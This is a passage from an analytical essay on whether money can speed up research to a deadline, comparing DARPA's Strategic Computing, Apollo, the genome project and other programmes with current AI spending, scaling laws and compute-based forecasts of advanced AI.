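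To meet further demonstration dates, the engineers wrote software for each test rather than for roads in general. Shadows, tracked-in dirt and the low autumn sun confused the vehicle. One road-finding program worked only on flat ground, another handled hills but not curves, and a third handled both but was too slow for the vehicle's computers. In November 1987 a reviewer from Carnegie Mellon University complained that the work was "too much demo-driven", and DARPA dropped the milestones. The deadline for laser ignition at Livermore later had a similar effect, as physicists there kept trying to achieve ignition when they needed to find out why their models were wrong.

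A shortage of money explains only part of this. The 1983 plan had spending levelling out at $150 million a year, for a total of roughly $1.3 billion over ten years, and the programme got about three quarters of that. Budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 disrupted it, but Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, cut AI funding mainly because he doubted that the field had any general principles to build on.

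Roland and Shiman conclude that a sponsor can schedule a project like Apollo because its components exist or are within reach, whereas Strategic Computing still had to invent some of its components. Their explanation fits the programme's software better than its hardware, which arrived early.

### Why the rules did not scale

MYCIN's programmers needed twenty person-years to produce 475 rules. At that rate, a system with 30,000 rules would take about 1,260 person-years. At $100,000 per person-year, it would cost $126 million, which DARPA could have afforded.

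The greater difficulty was that much of what people know is hard to put into rules. A doctor can explain why a test result suggests a certain infection, but nobody can explain how they tell a shadow from a ditch. Rules also cover only the situations someone anticipated, and each new rule can conflict with existing ones. Edward Feigenbaum, the leading champion of expert systems, later conceded that the first generation had been narrow and brittle.

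A separate American project, Cyc, tested whether more rules would help. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 at a research consortium that US companies had set up partly in response to Japan. To write down common sense, his team entered millions of statements over several decades. Cyc found some commercial uses but never came close to general intelligence, so a bigger budget for writing rules would probably not have rescued the programmes of the 1980s.

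Speech recognition did better because it relied less on hand-written rules. Its developers used statistical models that estimated from recordings which sounds and words were likely to follow one another. More recordings and faster chips improved these models.

### AlexNet at 1985 prices

The method that eventually worked for vision, the neural network, also learns from examples. It is a program with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure changes little by little until the network gives the right answers. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network, now called AlexNet, to recognise objects in photographs. In that year's main competition it made errors on about 15% of the images, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

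Training AlexNet took roughly 4.6 × 10^17 arithmetic operations. It went through 1.2 million photographs about 90 times, and each photograph needed about 4.3 billion operations per pass. The table shows how long the training would have taken on earlier machines, assuming that they ran at full speed without a break and that the 1983 computer did one operation per instruction.

| Hardware | Operations per second | Time to train AlexNet |
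|---|---|---|
| Fast conventional computer, 1983 | 40 million | About 360 years |
| Cray-2 supercomputer, 1985 | 1.9 billion | Nearly 8 years |
| Intel's Delta, partly paid for by DARPA, 1991 | 8.6 billion | About 20 months |
| Two graphics cards, 2012 | About 1 trillion | 5 to 6 days |

The two graphics cards used to train AlexNet cost about $1,000 in total. If a Cray-2 cost about $15 million, Strategic Computing's entire budget would have bought 67 of them. Together they could have trained AlexNet in about six weeks at full speed, or in four months at a more realistic third of that speed. On paper, a programme of this size could just about have paid for the calculation, but it would have needed more than twice as many Cray-2s as were ever built, a way to make them work on one network, and no other expenses for ten years.

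It would also have had nothing to train the network on. AlexNet's photographs came from the World Wide Web, which no AI programme of the 1980s had planned for, and people hired over the internet had labelled them. Bowen notes in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, another review of Roland and Shiman's book, that Tim Berners-Lee developed the web with almost no money while Strategic Computing was spending huge sums on AI.

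### A missing idea or missing compute

People still disagree about what the programmes of the 1980s lacked, and some think it was mainly an idea. The best evidence for this is that DARPA got its faster computers and the expert systems hardly improved. The speed of the best machines in the table rose more than two hundredfold between 1983 and 1991, or more than fourfold if one starts with the Cray-2. Yet Roland and Shiman found that AI could not exploit the faster machines. A better idea could also do a lot with little compute. In the early 1990s, a Carnegie Mellon vehicle controlled by a neural network drove at up to 100 km/h on a highway, far faster than the vehicle DARPA had cancelled. According to Roland and Shiman, Strategic Computing had discounted neural networks.

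Others think that the field mainly lacked cheap compute. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential account of the training procedure behind AlexNet in 1986. By 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues had trained a network of much the same design to read handwritten digits. AlexNet still took another 23 years, which suggests that the idea was not enough. *ARPA and SCI* paraphrases Hinton's explanation, which is that computers were thousands of times too slow, data sets were thousands of times too small, and researchers had got some details of the networks wrong.

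Those details were ideas too, and AlexNet used several that nobody had in 1989. But researchers found many of them by training one network after another to see what worked, which was possible only after each attempt became cheap. Paying 1985 prices to train a single AlexNet would have been a poor substitute, because the first attempt would very likely have failed.

A lack of computing power therefore seems to explain more of the long wait than the choice of method does, though the choice of method explains why so much of the spending on AI software achieved so little. If DARPA had backed neural networks in 1985, it might have had a better autonomous vehicle within ten years, but it would probably still have had to wait until the 2000s for a network that could recognise objects in ordinary photographs.

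No single programme could have made computing cheap enough. The cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about eight million between the Cray-2 and AlexNet's graphics cards. DARPA's chip research contributed to this, but most of the money came from people buying computers and, later, video games. Frederick Brooks, who had stated Brooks's law, partly anticipated this. As a member of a Pentagon advisory panel in 1984, he doubted that AI was ready for the products DARPA had promised, and recommended powerful microcomputers, which the market was already improving. A planner who took his advice could have projected how fast computing would get cheaper, but could not have worked out an arrival date without knowing how much computing machine vision would need.

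## What separates the programmes that met their dates

Strategic Computing got about three quarters of its planned money and missed most of its goals. In its early years, the Human Genome Project also got less than its planners had asked for, yet it finished ahead of schedule, so budget size can't be the main difference. The table compares these two programmes with nine others, using what their sponsors could have known when they committed. In the second column, a principle counts as shown if someone had already done a small or partial version of what the sponsors promised.

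| Programme | Principle shown? | Progress measurable? | Work divisible? | Longest unavoidable wait | Date met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb (1942, for mid-1945) | Mostly: a chain reaction, but no bomb | Yes | Yes | Building plants, then making the material | Nearly: about two weeks late |
| Apollo (1961, for 1969) | Yes, except for long flights with a crew | Yes | Yes | Test flights in sequence | Yes |
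| Cancer cure (1971, for 1976) | For about 4 of 200 cancers | Poorly | Partly | Years of following patients | No |
| US fusion plan (1976, for 1998) | No | Yes | Partly | Four to seven years per machine | No, but Congress did not fund it |
| Fifth Generation (1982, for 1992) | For small programs | For speed, not for conversation | Yes | None obvious | For the computers, not for conversation or translation |
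| Strategic Computing (1983, for 1993) | For narrow expert systems | Mostly | Poorly | Parts from other projects | Mostly not |
| Human genome (1990, for 2005) | Yes, on under 0.2% of the genome | Yes | Yes | Mapping before sequencing | Yes, except for the last 8% |
| HIV vaccine (1997, for 2007) | No | No | Partly | Several years per large trial | No |
| Laser ignition (2005, for 2011) | Not in a laboratory | Yes | Little, with one laser | Finishing the laser | No: 2022 |
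| Alzheimer's treatment (2012, for 2025) | No | Poorly | Partly | About 18 months per large trial | Only in a weak sense |
| COVID-19 vaccine (2020, for January 2021) | Mostly: patients recovered, and the target was known | Yes | Yes | About 12 weeks of safety checks | For the first doses, not for 300 million |

Four programmes met their main goal on time or very nearly: the bomb, Apollo, the genome and the COVID-19 vaccine. They are also the only four whose sponsors had already seen most of the principle work. (The fusion plan is not a fair test, since nobody paid for it.)

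The other columns separate the programmes less well. All four successes had a good way to measure progress, but so did the laser programme, whose physicists knew almost exactly how far they were from ignition but didn't know how to get closer. ICOT could divide its work among many engineers, but it still had no machine that could hold a conversation.

Unavoidable waits can rule out a date, though they do not show whether a programme will succeed. Doctors usually follow cancer patients for about five years before calling them cured. Members of Congress could therefore have worked out in 1970 that a treatment first tried in 1972 could not be proved a cure by 1976, however well it worked.

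Programmes that started from a small working version are the hardest to judge. By 1990, genome researchers had read about 5 million letters of DNA and needed 3 billion, 600 times as many. DARPA wanted an expert system with 30,000 rules, only 63 times as many as the 475 in MYCIN, an existing system. The genome project managed the larger jump because reading one stretch of DNA did not make the next one harder to read, while each new rule in an expert system could conflict with the existing ones. Whether the remaining work is more of the same therefore matters more than how small the working version is. A sponsor can test this fairly cheaply by funding an intermediate size first, as the genome agencies did with their pilot projects.

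### The Moon and the ghetto

In 1977 the economist Richard Nelson published *The Moon and the Ghetto*, about why a country that could land people on the Moon could not solve the problems of its inner cities. Nelson (2011) was still working on the puzzle in *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, which contrasts the great advances against disease with the lack of progress in how schools teach children.

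*On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (Nelson, 2002) attributes uneven progress partly to money. Drug companies, for example, have done little about some tropical diseases because they expect little profit from patients in poor countries. But many other problems remain unsolved even though anyone who solved them would get rich. Nelson thinks the main difference is how well people understand what they are trying to improve, and that this depends on how well they can experiment.

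Know-how advances quickly where people can change one thing, soon see clearly whether it helped, and repeat the result elsewhere. Aircraft designers could test a new shape in a wind tunnel without building the whole aeroplane. Teachers have no similar test. A method that works in one classroom often fails in another, nobody can say exactly which part of it mattered, and its lasting effects on the children may take years to appear.

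Good experiments can make up for a missing theory. Sailors learned that limes prevented scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamins, because lime juice is easy to specify and its effect was clear. Where understanding is weak and experiments are uninformative, Nelson calls spending on better practice "a poor bet, and a likely waste of money". He recommends funding the underlying science first, though he admits that scientists often make this argument out of self-interest.

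In 2008 Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, turned these ideas into three rules for when research can solve a social problem. They published them in *Nature*, and ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* gives a summary:

1. The technology must largely embody the link between cause and effect. A vaccine works in almost anyone who receives it, even in a badly run health system.
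2. People must be able to judge its effects by clear and fairly uncontroversial criteria.
3. The research should improve a standardised technical core that already exists.

When a problem does not meet these conditions, Sarewitz and Nelson think officials should present the research as a long-term exploration with a significant chance of failure.

The first rule does little to sort the programmes in the table, because a working fusion reactor or a cure for cancer would also satisfy it. The second is close to the table's column on measurement. The third does the most to separate the programmes, and it fits Apollo's rockets and the genome project's use of Sanger's method. It fits the bomb badly, because in 1942 nobody had a standard way to make uranium-235 or plutonium in quantity. It would also have wrongly reassured DARPA, since expert systems were an existing core that the agency set out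 to improve.

Vaccines, the main example in the 2008 article, show that whether a project passes the third rule can depend heavily on how its sponsor describes the problem. The article came out twelve years before the COVID-19 vaccines, so their success counts in its favour. But an HIV vaccine passes the third rule if the core is vaccination in general and fails if the core has to be a way of making people immune to HIV. Sarewitz was more careful in 2021, writing in *The Vaccine Exception*, in Issues in Science and Technology, that vaccines are "an exception, not an exemplar" for science policy.

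Nelson's older idea, that technologies advance faster when experiments give quick, clear results, explains the difference better. Physicists could test a chain reaction in a pile and enrich tiny samples of uranium before anyone built a plant. The idea also fits the contrast between HIV drugs, which doctors could judge within weeks, and HIV vaccines. But it doesn't predict when a technology will arrive. The laser at Livermore gave a clear result with every shot, and ignition still came more than ten years late.

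Nelson also misjudged one of his examples. In 2002 he cited breast cancer as a disease on which medicine had made little progress, partly because doctors could not get persuasive evidence about treatments. Yet treatment accounts for most of the breast cancer deaths that Americans have avoided since 1975, and some of that progress was under way when he wrote.

### What research money buys on average

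Eleven well-known programmes are a small and unusual sample. Economists have studied research spending across many more projects, but most measure papers, patents or productivity rather than how long it takes to reach a goal.

Extra funding can raise scientists' pay before it produces more research, because most research money goes on salaries and it takes years to train a scientist. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) used US survey data on wages and found that pay rose significantly when federal research spending rose, above all for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was closest to defence. Postrel, in *rerouting the pork barrel*, reports that civil and mining engineers did not get the same rises. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research money achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. If so, a sponsor who expects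 extra money to buy 13 to 15 more years of scientists' work would get about ten.

*Defensive Hiring*, which links US patents from 1970 to 2019 to the stock market value of inventions, finds that a 10% higher payoff in a field attracts only about 1.4% more inventors to it. Since 1996 the figure has been about 0.7%. This limits how quickly a sponsor can expand a field. Higher pay can draw in more students over ten or fifteen years, but a programme with a five-year deadline mostly has to bid for the people already in the field.

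The near doubling of the US National Institutes of Health budget, from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, was close to an experiment in sudden growth. After allowing for the rising cost of research, the increase was 66%. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, found no clear evidence that the extra money raised scientific output. American laboratories published more biomedical papers each year, but the number did not grow much faster than before, and biology and medicine did not gain a larger share of the country's scientific articles.

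The two economists caution that nobody knows what would have happened without the extra money, and that a count of papers misses any improvement in their quality. They also cite a study by Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren, who compared scientists who had just won an NIH grant with those who had just missed one. Winning a grant had only a small effect on how much the scientists published, perhaps partly because some of the losers found money elsewhere.

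Freeman and Van Reenen object mainly to the speed of the increase. Opening five laboratories at once is likely to cause more than five times the disruption of opening one, so a gradual rise should produce more research for the same money. The end of the boom was worse. Congress almost froze the budget after 2003, and by 2007 inflation had cut its value by 6.6%. Young scientists who had trained during the boom then had to compete for fewer grants. The National Cancer Institute had gone through much the same cycle in the 1970s.

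Their advice is sensible for a government that wants more science in general. It is less useful to a sponsor with a deadline, who needs the money to take effect before then and may accept some waste to get a result sooner. The NIH experience suggests that the waste can be large.

Research grants do produce results when budgets grow more steadily. NIH reviewers score applications, and each institute funds the best ones until its money runs out. Whether a project lands just above or just below the cutoff is largely luck, so some areas of research receive a little more money than they otherwise would. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) compared this extra funding with the patents that companies later took out, using data from 1980 to 2012. An extra $10 million led to 2.7 more patents.

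About half of those patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. On average, a sponsor who spends $10 million on Alzheimer's disease might expect between one and two company patents on Alzheimer's. The benefits to other diseases give society a good reason to fund research, but much of the benefit won't help a sponsor who wants a particular result by a set date. Turning a patent into a treatment that works also takes much more research.

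The same amount of research tends to achieve less as a field matures. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares the number of researchers with the rate of progress in several industries. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a chip about every two years. Chipmakers kept to that schedule for decades, but doing so eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips fell by about 7% a year, according to a passage quoted by Conversable Economist (2020). Across the US economy it has halved every 13 years, according to an earlier version of the study cited in Warsh's *The great productivity stagnation*.

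If each advance in chips kept making the next one harder at the historical rate, and companies stopped hiring, progress that would have taken ten years at the old pace would take about 14 and a half, and twenty years' worth would take about 44. A planner who extends a past trend is therefore assuming, often without saying so, that somebody will keep increasing the budget. Moore's law also shows that spending can keep an industry on schedule for a long time if sponsors are willing to pay more for each step.

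The most useful evidence on how long research funding takes to produce gains comes from *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023, updated December 2025). Fieldhouse and Mertens examined every significant change in the research budgets of five large US agencies since the Second World War and identified those that Congress had not made in response to the state of the economy or of technology. They then tracked the productivity of American businesses for up to 15 years. Civilian research had estimated returns of 140 to 210%, but the gains became statistically clear only after 8 to 15 years. They found little evidence of gains from defence research within 15 years.

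Research can be an excellent investment and still produce results too late for its sponsor. Congress gave cancer researchers about five years, and Clinton gave HIV researchers ten. The comparison is a little unfair, because a new technology has to spread through the economy before it raises productivity, while a sponsor may only want the first working version. The study also isn't fully independent of the famous cases, since NASA received most of the additional civilian money.

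Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, traced all the inventions funded by the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime agency that Vannevar Bush ran. The places where it spent money became centres of technology, with more new companies and more high-tech jobs until at least the 1970s. The agency had not planned this. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat observe that people who want to copy the wartime effort usually cite the Manhattan Project, although the agency's work was far more varied. Much of that work was applied research, such as finding ways to mass-produce penicillin. The war made the funding urgent, but Alexander Fleming had already discovered penicillin in 1928, so the work did not have to wait for the discovery.

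### The hindsight objection

Someone who already knows how each programme ended can easily fill in the table's second column from the outcome, inferring that the science was ready for Apollo because it reached the Moon and not ready for the war on cancer because it failed. If "the science was ready" only means "the programme worked", it doesn't explain the outcome and would not have helped a sponsor in 1971.

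Testing this requires looking only at judgements people made before the result. Every programme below had critics who said its goal or date was unrealistic.

| Who doubted, and when | Main reason | Were they right? |
|---|---|---|
| President's science advisers on a Moon landing before 1975 (1960) | Cost and pace of earlier rockets | No |
| Spiegelman and McKenzie on a planned cure for cancer (1971) | No theory of why cells grow out of control | Yes |
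| Brooks on DARPA's AI products (1984) | AI methods not ready | Yes |
| Many biologists on the human genome (late 1980s) | Sequencing far too slow | No |
| Baltimore on an early HIV vaccine (1997) | No natural immunity to imitate | Yes |
| JASON on laser ignition in 2010 (2005 and 2009) | Unsolved scientific and technical problems | Yes |
| Critics of Operation Warp Speed (2020) | No new vaccine had ever taken under four years | No |

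The doubters were right four times out of seven, which is little better than chance. A government that had listened to all of them would have avoided some bad promises but also given up Apollo, the Human Genome Project and Operation Warp Speed.

The critics who turned out to be right had pointed to something nobody knew how to do or explain, while those who were wrong had mostly pointed to how slow or expensive the work had been so far. That makes sense, because money and engineering can often make a known method faster and cheaper but are much less reliable at supplying a missing explanation.

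This pattern deserves some suspicion because it was drawn from seven cases whose outcomes were already known. It also has at least one clear exception. Most experts had a specific technical reason to think Celera's shotgun method would fail, and it worked. Stephen Bodner also had a specific reason to doubt Livermore's laser. He was right that it would miss its deadline, but wrong if he meant that it would never ignite its fuel.

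The optimists also differed in their evidence. George Low's group and Fauci each had specific evidence that the goal was within reach, while Sidney Farber was generalising from the few cancers that doctors could cure. Livermore is harder to classify, because its scientists also had specific evidence, but it came from simulations that they had never been able to check against a target that ignited.

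People were much worse at predicting how long something would take than at identifying what was missing. Bush's estimate for the bomb was off by about two weeks, but he was exceptional. The vaccine experts surveyed in 2020 were about five months too pessimistic. Baltimore's "at least ten years" for an HIV vaccine was correct, but it would have been just as correct if the vaccine had come in 2008. On this record, a sponsor who asks experts what is still missing will often get a useful answer, but asking them for the year is much less useful unless nothing important is missing.

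In 1971 Congress could hear both useful and bad answers about curing cancer from two equally eminent scientists, Farber and Spiegelman. It could have asked each of them what researchers still had to learn before they could cure most cancers and whether anyone knew how to learn it, but Rettig's history suggests that few people in Washington wanted to ask.

### Paying for the discovery itself

Sponsors who take these lessons too far and refuse to spend anything until the science is ready also make a mistake, because somebody has to pay for the science. In the invented example at the start, a missing discovery had a 4% chance of turning up each year, whatever anyone spent. If more money for basic research could instead double that chance to 8%, the chance of having the discovery within ten years would rise from 34% to 57%, and the average wait would fall from 25 years to 12 and a half. Sponsors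 still could not promise a date, but shortening the average wait that much would be worth a great deal.

Nobody can measure such an effect for a single discovery, but the history shows that money can help in this way. The search for a human cancer virus helped biologists find cancer genes, and research on HIV helped prepare for COVID-19 vaccines. By Nelson's test, the cancer virus programme was a poor bet for getting a vaccine but a fairly good one for funding basic biology.

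In both cases the benefit went largely to a goal other than the sponsor's, as Azoulay and his colleagues also found for NIH grants. COVID-19 vaccines, for example, don't meet a deadline set for an HIV vaccine. The main weakness of the argument that more money would have brought a particular discovery sooner is that it usually relies on examples of money that sped up a different one.

Money seems to help discovery most when it makes each attempt cheaper or more informative. Cheaper computing did this for neural networks, and small trials are now doing it for HIV vaccines. Nelson similarly argues that people may have to change a technology before scientists can study it properly, and he warns that this can take a long time. Paying for more attempts of the old kind helps less, as at Livermore in 2012. Trying several approaches also helps, unless they all depend on the same idea, as Janssen's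 two large HIV trials did.

A deadline makes spending on better instruments hard to defend, because a year spent on them looks like a year lost. DARPA's vehicle engineers worked towards the next demonstration instead. The genome planners avoided the problem by making cheaper sequencing one of the goals for their first five years.

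## What AI spending has bought so far

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet $195 to $205 billion and Meta $130 to $145 billion, according to EMARKETER's *Big Tech’s AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand*. Microsoft is on course for about $170 billion. The four companies' total is roughly $715 to $740 billion, mostly for AI data centres, up from about $410 billion in 2025. Adjusted for inflation, the 2026 total is more than twice the entire cost of Apollo. The companies have no single programme or common target year, but they and their investors expect the money to bring much more capable AI within a few years.

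### From dollars to trained models

Most of the money buys chips, buildings to put them in and a supply of electricity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon's data centre for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion. It has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and as much computing power as 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which works out at $50,000 per H100 equivalent.

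An AI company divides its compute (the amount of calculation it can do) between answering users' requests, training new models and running experiments. The experiments are mostly small training runs to find out which changes to the method help. At OpenAI in 2024, experiments seem to have used far more compute than the final training of the models it released. Training Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly a billion times as many as training AlexNet in 2012. Running at 40% of their top speed, the New Carlisle chips could complete Grok 4's training in about three weeks.

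Compute has grown faster than spending, partly because each generation of chips performs more computation per dollar. All but the first line of this table come from Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, including You's estimates.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Capital spending of the four companies, 2025 to 2026 | About 1.8 times |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times |
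| World's stock of AI compute, 2025 | 3 times |
| Largest single AI data centre, since August 2024 | About 3.3 times |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2024 and 2025 | About 4 times |
| Compute for training leading language models, since 2020 | About 5 times |

The leading AI companies' computing power has grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips because they have taken a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI finds that they still don't use most of the world's AI compute, so their share can keep rising for a while. Once they do, they can grow only as fast as chipmakers can supply them. The chip supply is still growing quickly, though much more slowly than in 2023, when the combined computing power of new chips grew about sixfold.

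Some of the extra money buys no extra compute. Amazon raised its 2026 budget from $200 billion to $220 billion because memory chips had become more expensive. Goolsbee similarly found that part of research funding went to higher pay for the same scientists.

### Why compute has to multiply

Companies keep building larger data centres because of scaling laws, which relate the size of a training run to how well the resulting model predicts text. The usual measure of prediction is the loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. Researchers at OpenAI described the pattern in 2020. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

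L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the amount of training text, counted in words or pieces of words. E is a floor that no model can get below, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A and B are constants, and the exponents α and β came out at 0.34 and 0.28. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a company can use its compute for a bigger model or for more text. If it balances the two in the best way, the part of the loss above E falls as compute grows, in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15.

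Ten times the compute removes only about 30% of the excess loss. Halving the excess takes about 90 times the compute by DeepMind's figures, or about 50 times by a later correction of them, and each further halving takes the same multiple again. A company that keeps using the same methods therefore has to multiply its compute by the same factor each year to make steady progress, and would make none by training equally large models every year.

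AI scaling laws, like those fusion researchers used in the 1970s, are fitted to experiments and have little theory behind them. The AI laws have held over a far wider range than the fusion laws had in 1976. But they predict loss, and nobody knows what loss a model would need to do an accountant's job. They also assume fixed methods, and at OpenAI the loss has fallen much faster since early 2026 than such laws would predict.

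An older estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that extrapolating from budgets alone can be misleading. CSET projected that a billion-dollar version of one model would pass only about 80% of a set of tests, and a trillion-dollar version 90%. By then, people had already exceeded both scores by using existing models more cleverly.

### Fourteen points a year

The Epoch Capabilities Index is probably the best public measure of what AI spending has bought so far. It combines many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, choosing the values that best fit the scores. This allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores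 150.

The best score rose by 6 points a year until reasoning models arrived in September 2024, and the best reasoning models have since gained about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Reasoning models write out many steps of working before they answer. Growth in spending doesn't explain the change very well, because training compute was growing about fivefold a year both before and after it, and growth in chip sales had slowed since 2023. The faster progress seems to have come mainly from a new method. But reasoning models use a great deal of compute, in training and in every answer, and companies could adopt them quickly because they already had the chips.

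Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026. This was six points above the trend, or about five months ahead, and at the top of the range in which Epoch AI expected 90% of new leading models to fall. The previous record, 169 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was also above the trend. Some of the jump may be noise, since the best score had not moved between early June and mid-August and had fallen slightly behind the trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention that AI may now be speeding up AI research, but caution that the score is only one data point.

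Models that score high on the index can still fall short on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's offices. None of them, including the two that lead the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

### How much of the progress is algorithms

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. Researchers often combine it with hardware in one number, effective compute, which is the compute used multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If methods become three times as efficient, a company can do with one chip what used to take three.

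According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and a 2024 study found that algorithms became two to six times as efficient each year. On these figures, compute doubles 2.3 times a year and algorithmic efficiency doubles 1 to 2.6 times, so algorithms account for between 30% and just over half of the growth in effective compute.

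Newer work questions whether the gains from larger training runs can be separated from the gains from better methods. Earlier researchers had estimated that language-model training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tried to reproduce this figure by removing the main innovations from small models one at a time. Even with estimates from other papers added, the innovations explained less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. Two such changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch to the transformer, a network design that handles all the words of a passage at once. The other was training smaller models on more text, as a DeepMind formula recommends.

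*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of an innovation that saves about 10% in a training run of 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. If innovations work this way, the measured efficiency of companies' methods improves each year as they scale up, even if nobody has a new idea. The usual accounts then understate the contribution of money, because some of what they count as algorithmic progress came from buying chips.

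*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) takes this to an extreme with a model in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. If T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms, capability is in effect T × A until A reaches T. Beyond that point it stays at T × T, so a company that stopped adding compute could go on improving its algorithms for years and gain nothing.

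There are two good objections to drawing that conclusion about the real world. First, the same paper points out that researchers may have found methods suited to large training runs because their employers were planning large runs. With fixed compute, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. Second, Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, at close to their current scale, so the figures they rely on would contain little of this effect. Outsiders cannot check this, so he also wants the companies to publish the data.

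The evidence from small models also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that companies keep many of their newer methods secret, so a study of published methods could miss much of the recent progress. Compute probably drives a substantial part of algorithmic progress, both by increasing the gains from known methods and by making more experiments possible, but nobody has a good estimate of how large that part is today.

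### A thousandfold gain at invented rates

The rates in this example are made up. A company's growing budget multiplies its effective compute by 2.5 each year, better hardware by 1.4 and better algorithms by 3. Together they multiply it by 10.5 a year, so a thousandfold gain takes 2.9 years (log 1,000 / log 10.5). If the budget stays at today's level, hardware and algorithms still multiply effective compute by 4.2 a year, and the same gain takes 4.8 years.

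This assumes that algorithms improve just as fast without the extra compute. The table also shows what happens if their yearly gain drops from threefold to twofold, or if their progress slows as much as the growth of compute does. Compute grows only 27% as fast as before, counted in doublings, so the same slowdown would cut the yearly gain from algorithms to about 1.34-fold.

| Case | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to a thousandfold gain | Total cost, in years of today's budget |
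|---|---|---|---|
| Budget keeps growing | 10.5 times | 2.9 years | 15.0 |
| Flat budget, algorithms unaffected | 4.2 times | 4.8 years | 4.8 |
| Flat budget, algorithms slow to 2 | 2.8 times | 6.7 years | 6.7 |
| Flat budget, algorithms slow with compute | 1.9 times | 10.9 years | 10.9 |

If algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute, the company pays three times as much to finish less than two years sooner, about as poor a bargain as Apollo's crash option. If it depends fully on compute, the company pays 38% more to finish eight years sooner. The value of the spending therefore depends largely on where algorithmic progress comes from, which is disputed.

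By the end of the first case, the annual budget is almost 15 times its starting size. For the four companies together, that would be nearly $11 trillion a year, or about a third of the US economy. Their combined budgets can't grow this fast for three years, although a single company's might if it took a larger share of the world's chips.

A thousandfold gain isn't the same as AGI either. If AGI needed a millionfold gain, reaching it in the first case would take 5.9 years, and the annual budget would have to grow more than 200-fold.

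### Forecasts that start from a budget

To calculate an arrival date from such rates, a forecaster also has to estimate how much compute AGI needs. People made forecasts long before anyone tried this. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy was the first detailed attempt to forecast advanced AI from compute and spending. She took several estimates of the computation required from biology, ranging from about 10^24 operations, roughly what a human brain does between birth and adulthood, to 10^41, for all the brains in the history of evolution. She adjusted these for the inefficiency of machine learning, weighted them by plausibility, and estimated when somebody could afford a training run of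 the required size. She expected the largest training budget to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of US national income. Her median date was 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

Funding matters a lot in her model. At the rates she assumed for hardware and algorithms, keeping the budget at $1 billion would have delayed her median arrival date by more than ten years. But her largest error so far was probably about how fast algorithms improve. She assumed they would halve the compute needed every two or three years, while the later estimates suggest they at least halve it every year.

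Epoch AI's GATE model, from 2025, works out the compute requirement in a similar way and adds two kinds of feedback. As AI automates more tasks, the economy grows and can pay for more chips, and automating some of AI research speeds up progress. GATE also calculates investment rather than assuming it. Simulated investors keep investing as long as they expect automation to repay them, and in the standard version they soon invest trillions of dollars. Real investors have been much more cautious, so they must either doubt that full automation is so close or face obstacles that the model leaves out. GATE is therefore more useful for estimating how much would be worth spending than for predicting what happens if the money stops.

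*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* asks that question directly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a measure from METR, a group that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that it completes half the time. Both time horizons and compute have grown at steady exponential rates since 2019. If algorithmic progress itself comes from spending on compute, it follows that:

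future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of time horizons. The study applied this to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows towards 2030. On that path, models would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks about seven years later than if the old trend continued. The delay is shorter for 50% reliability, because models make more of the necessary progress before compute growth slows.

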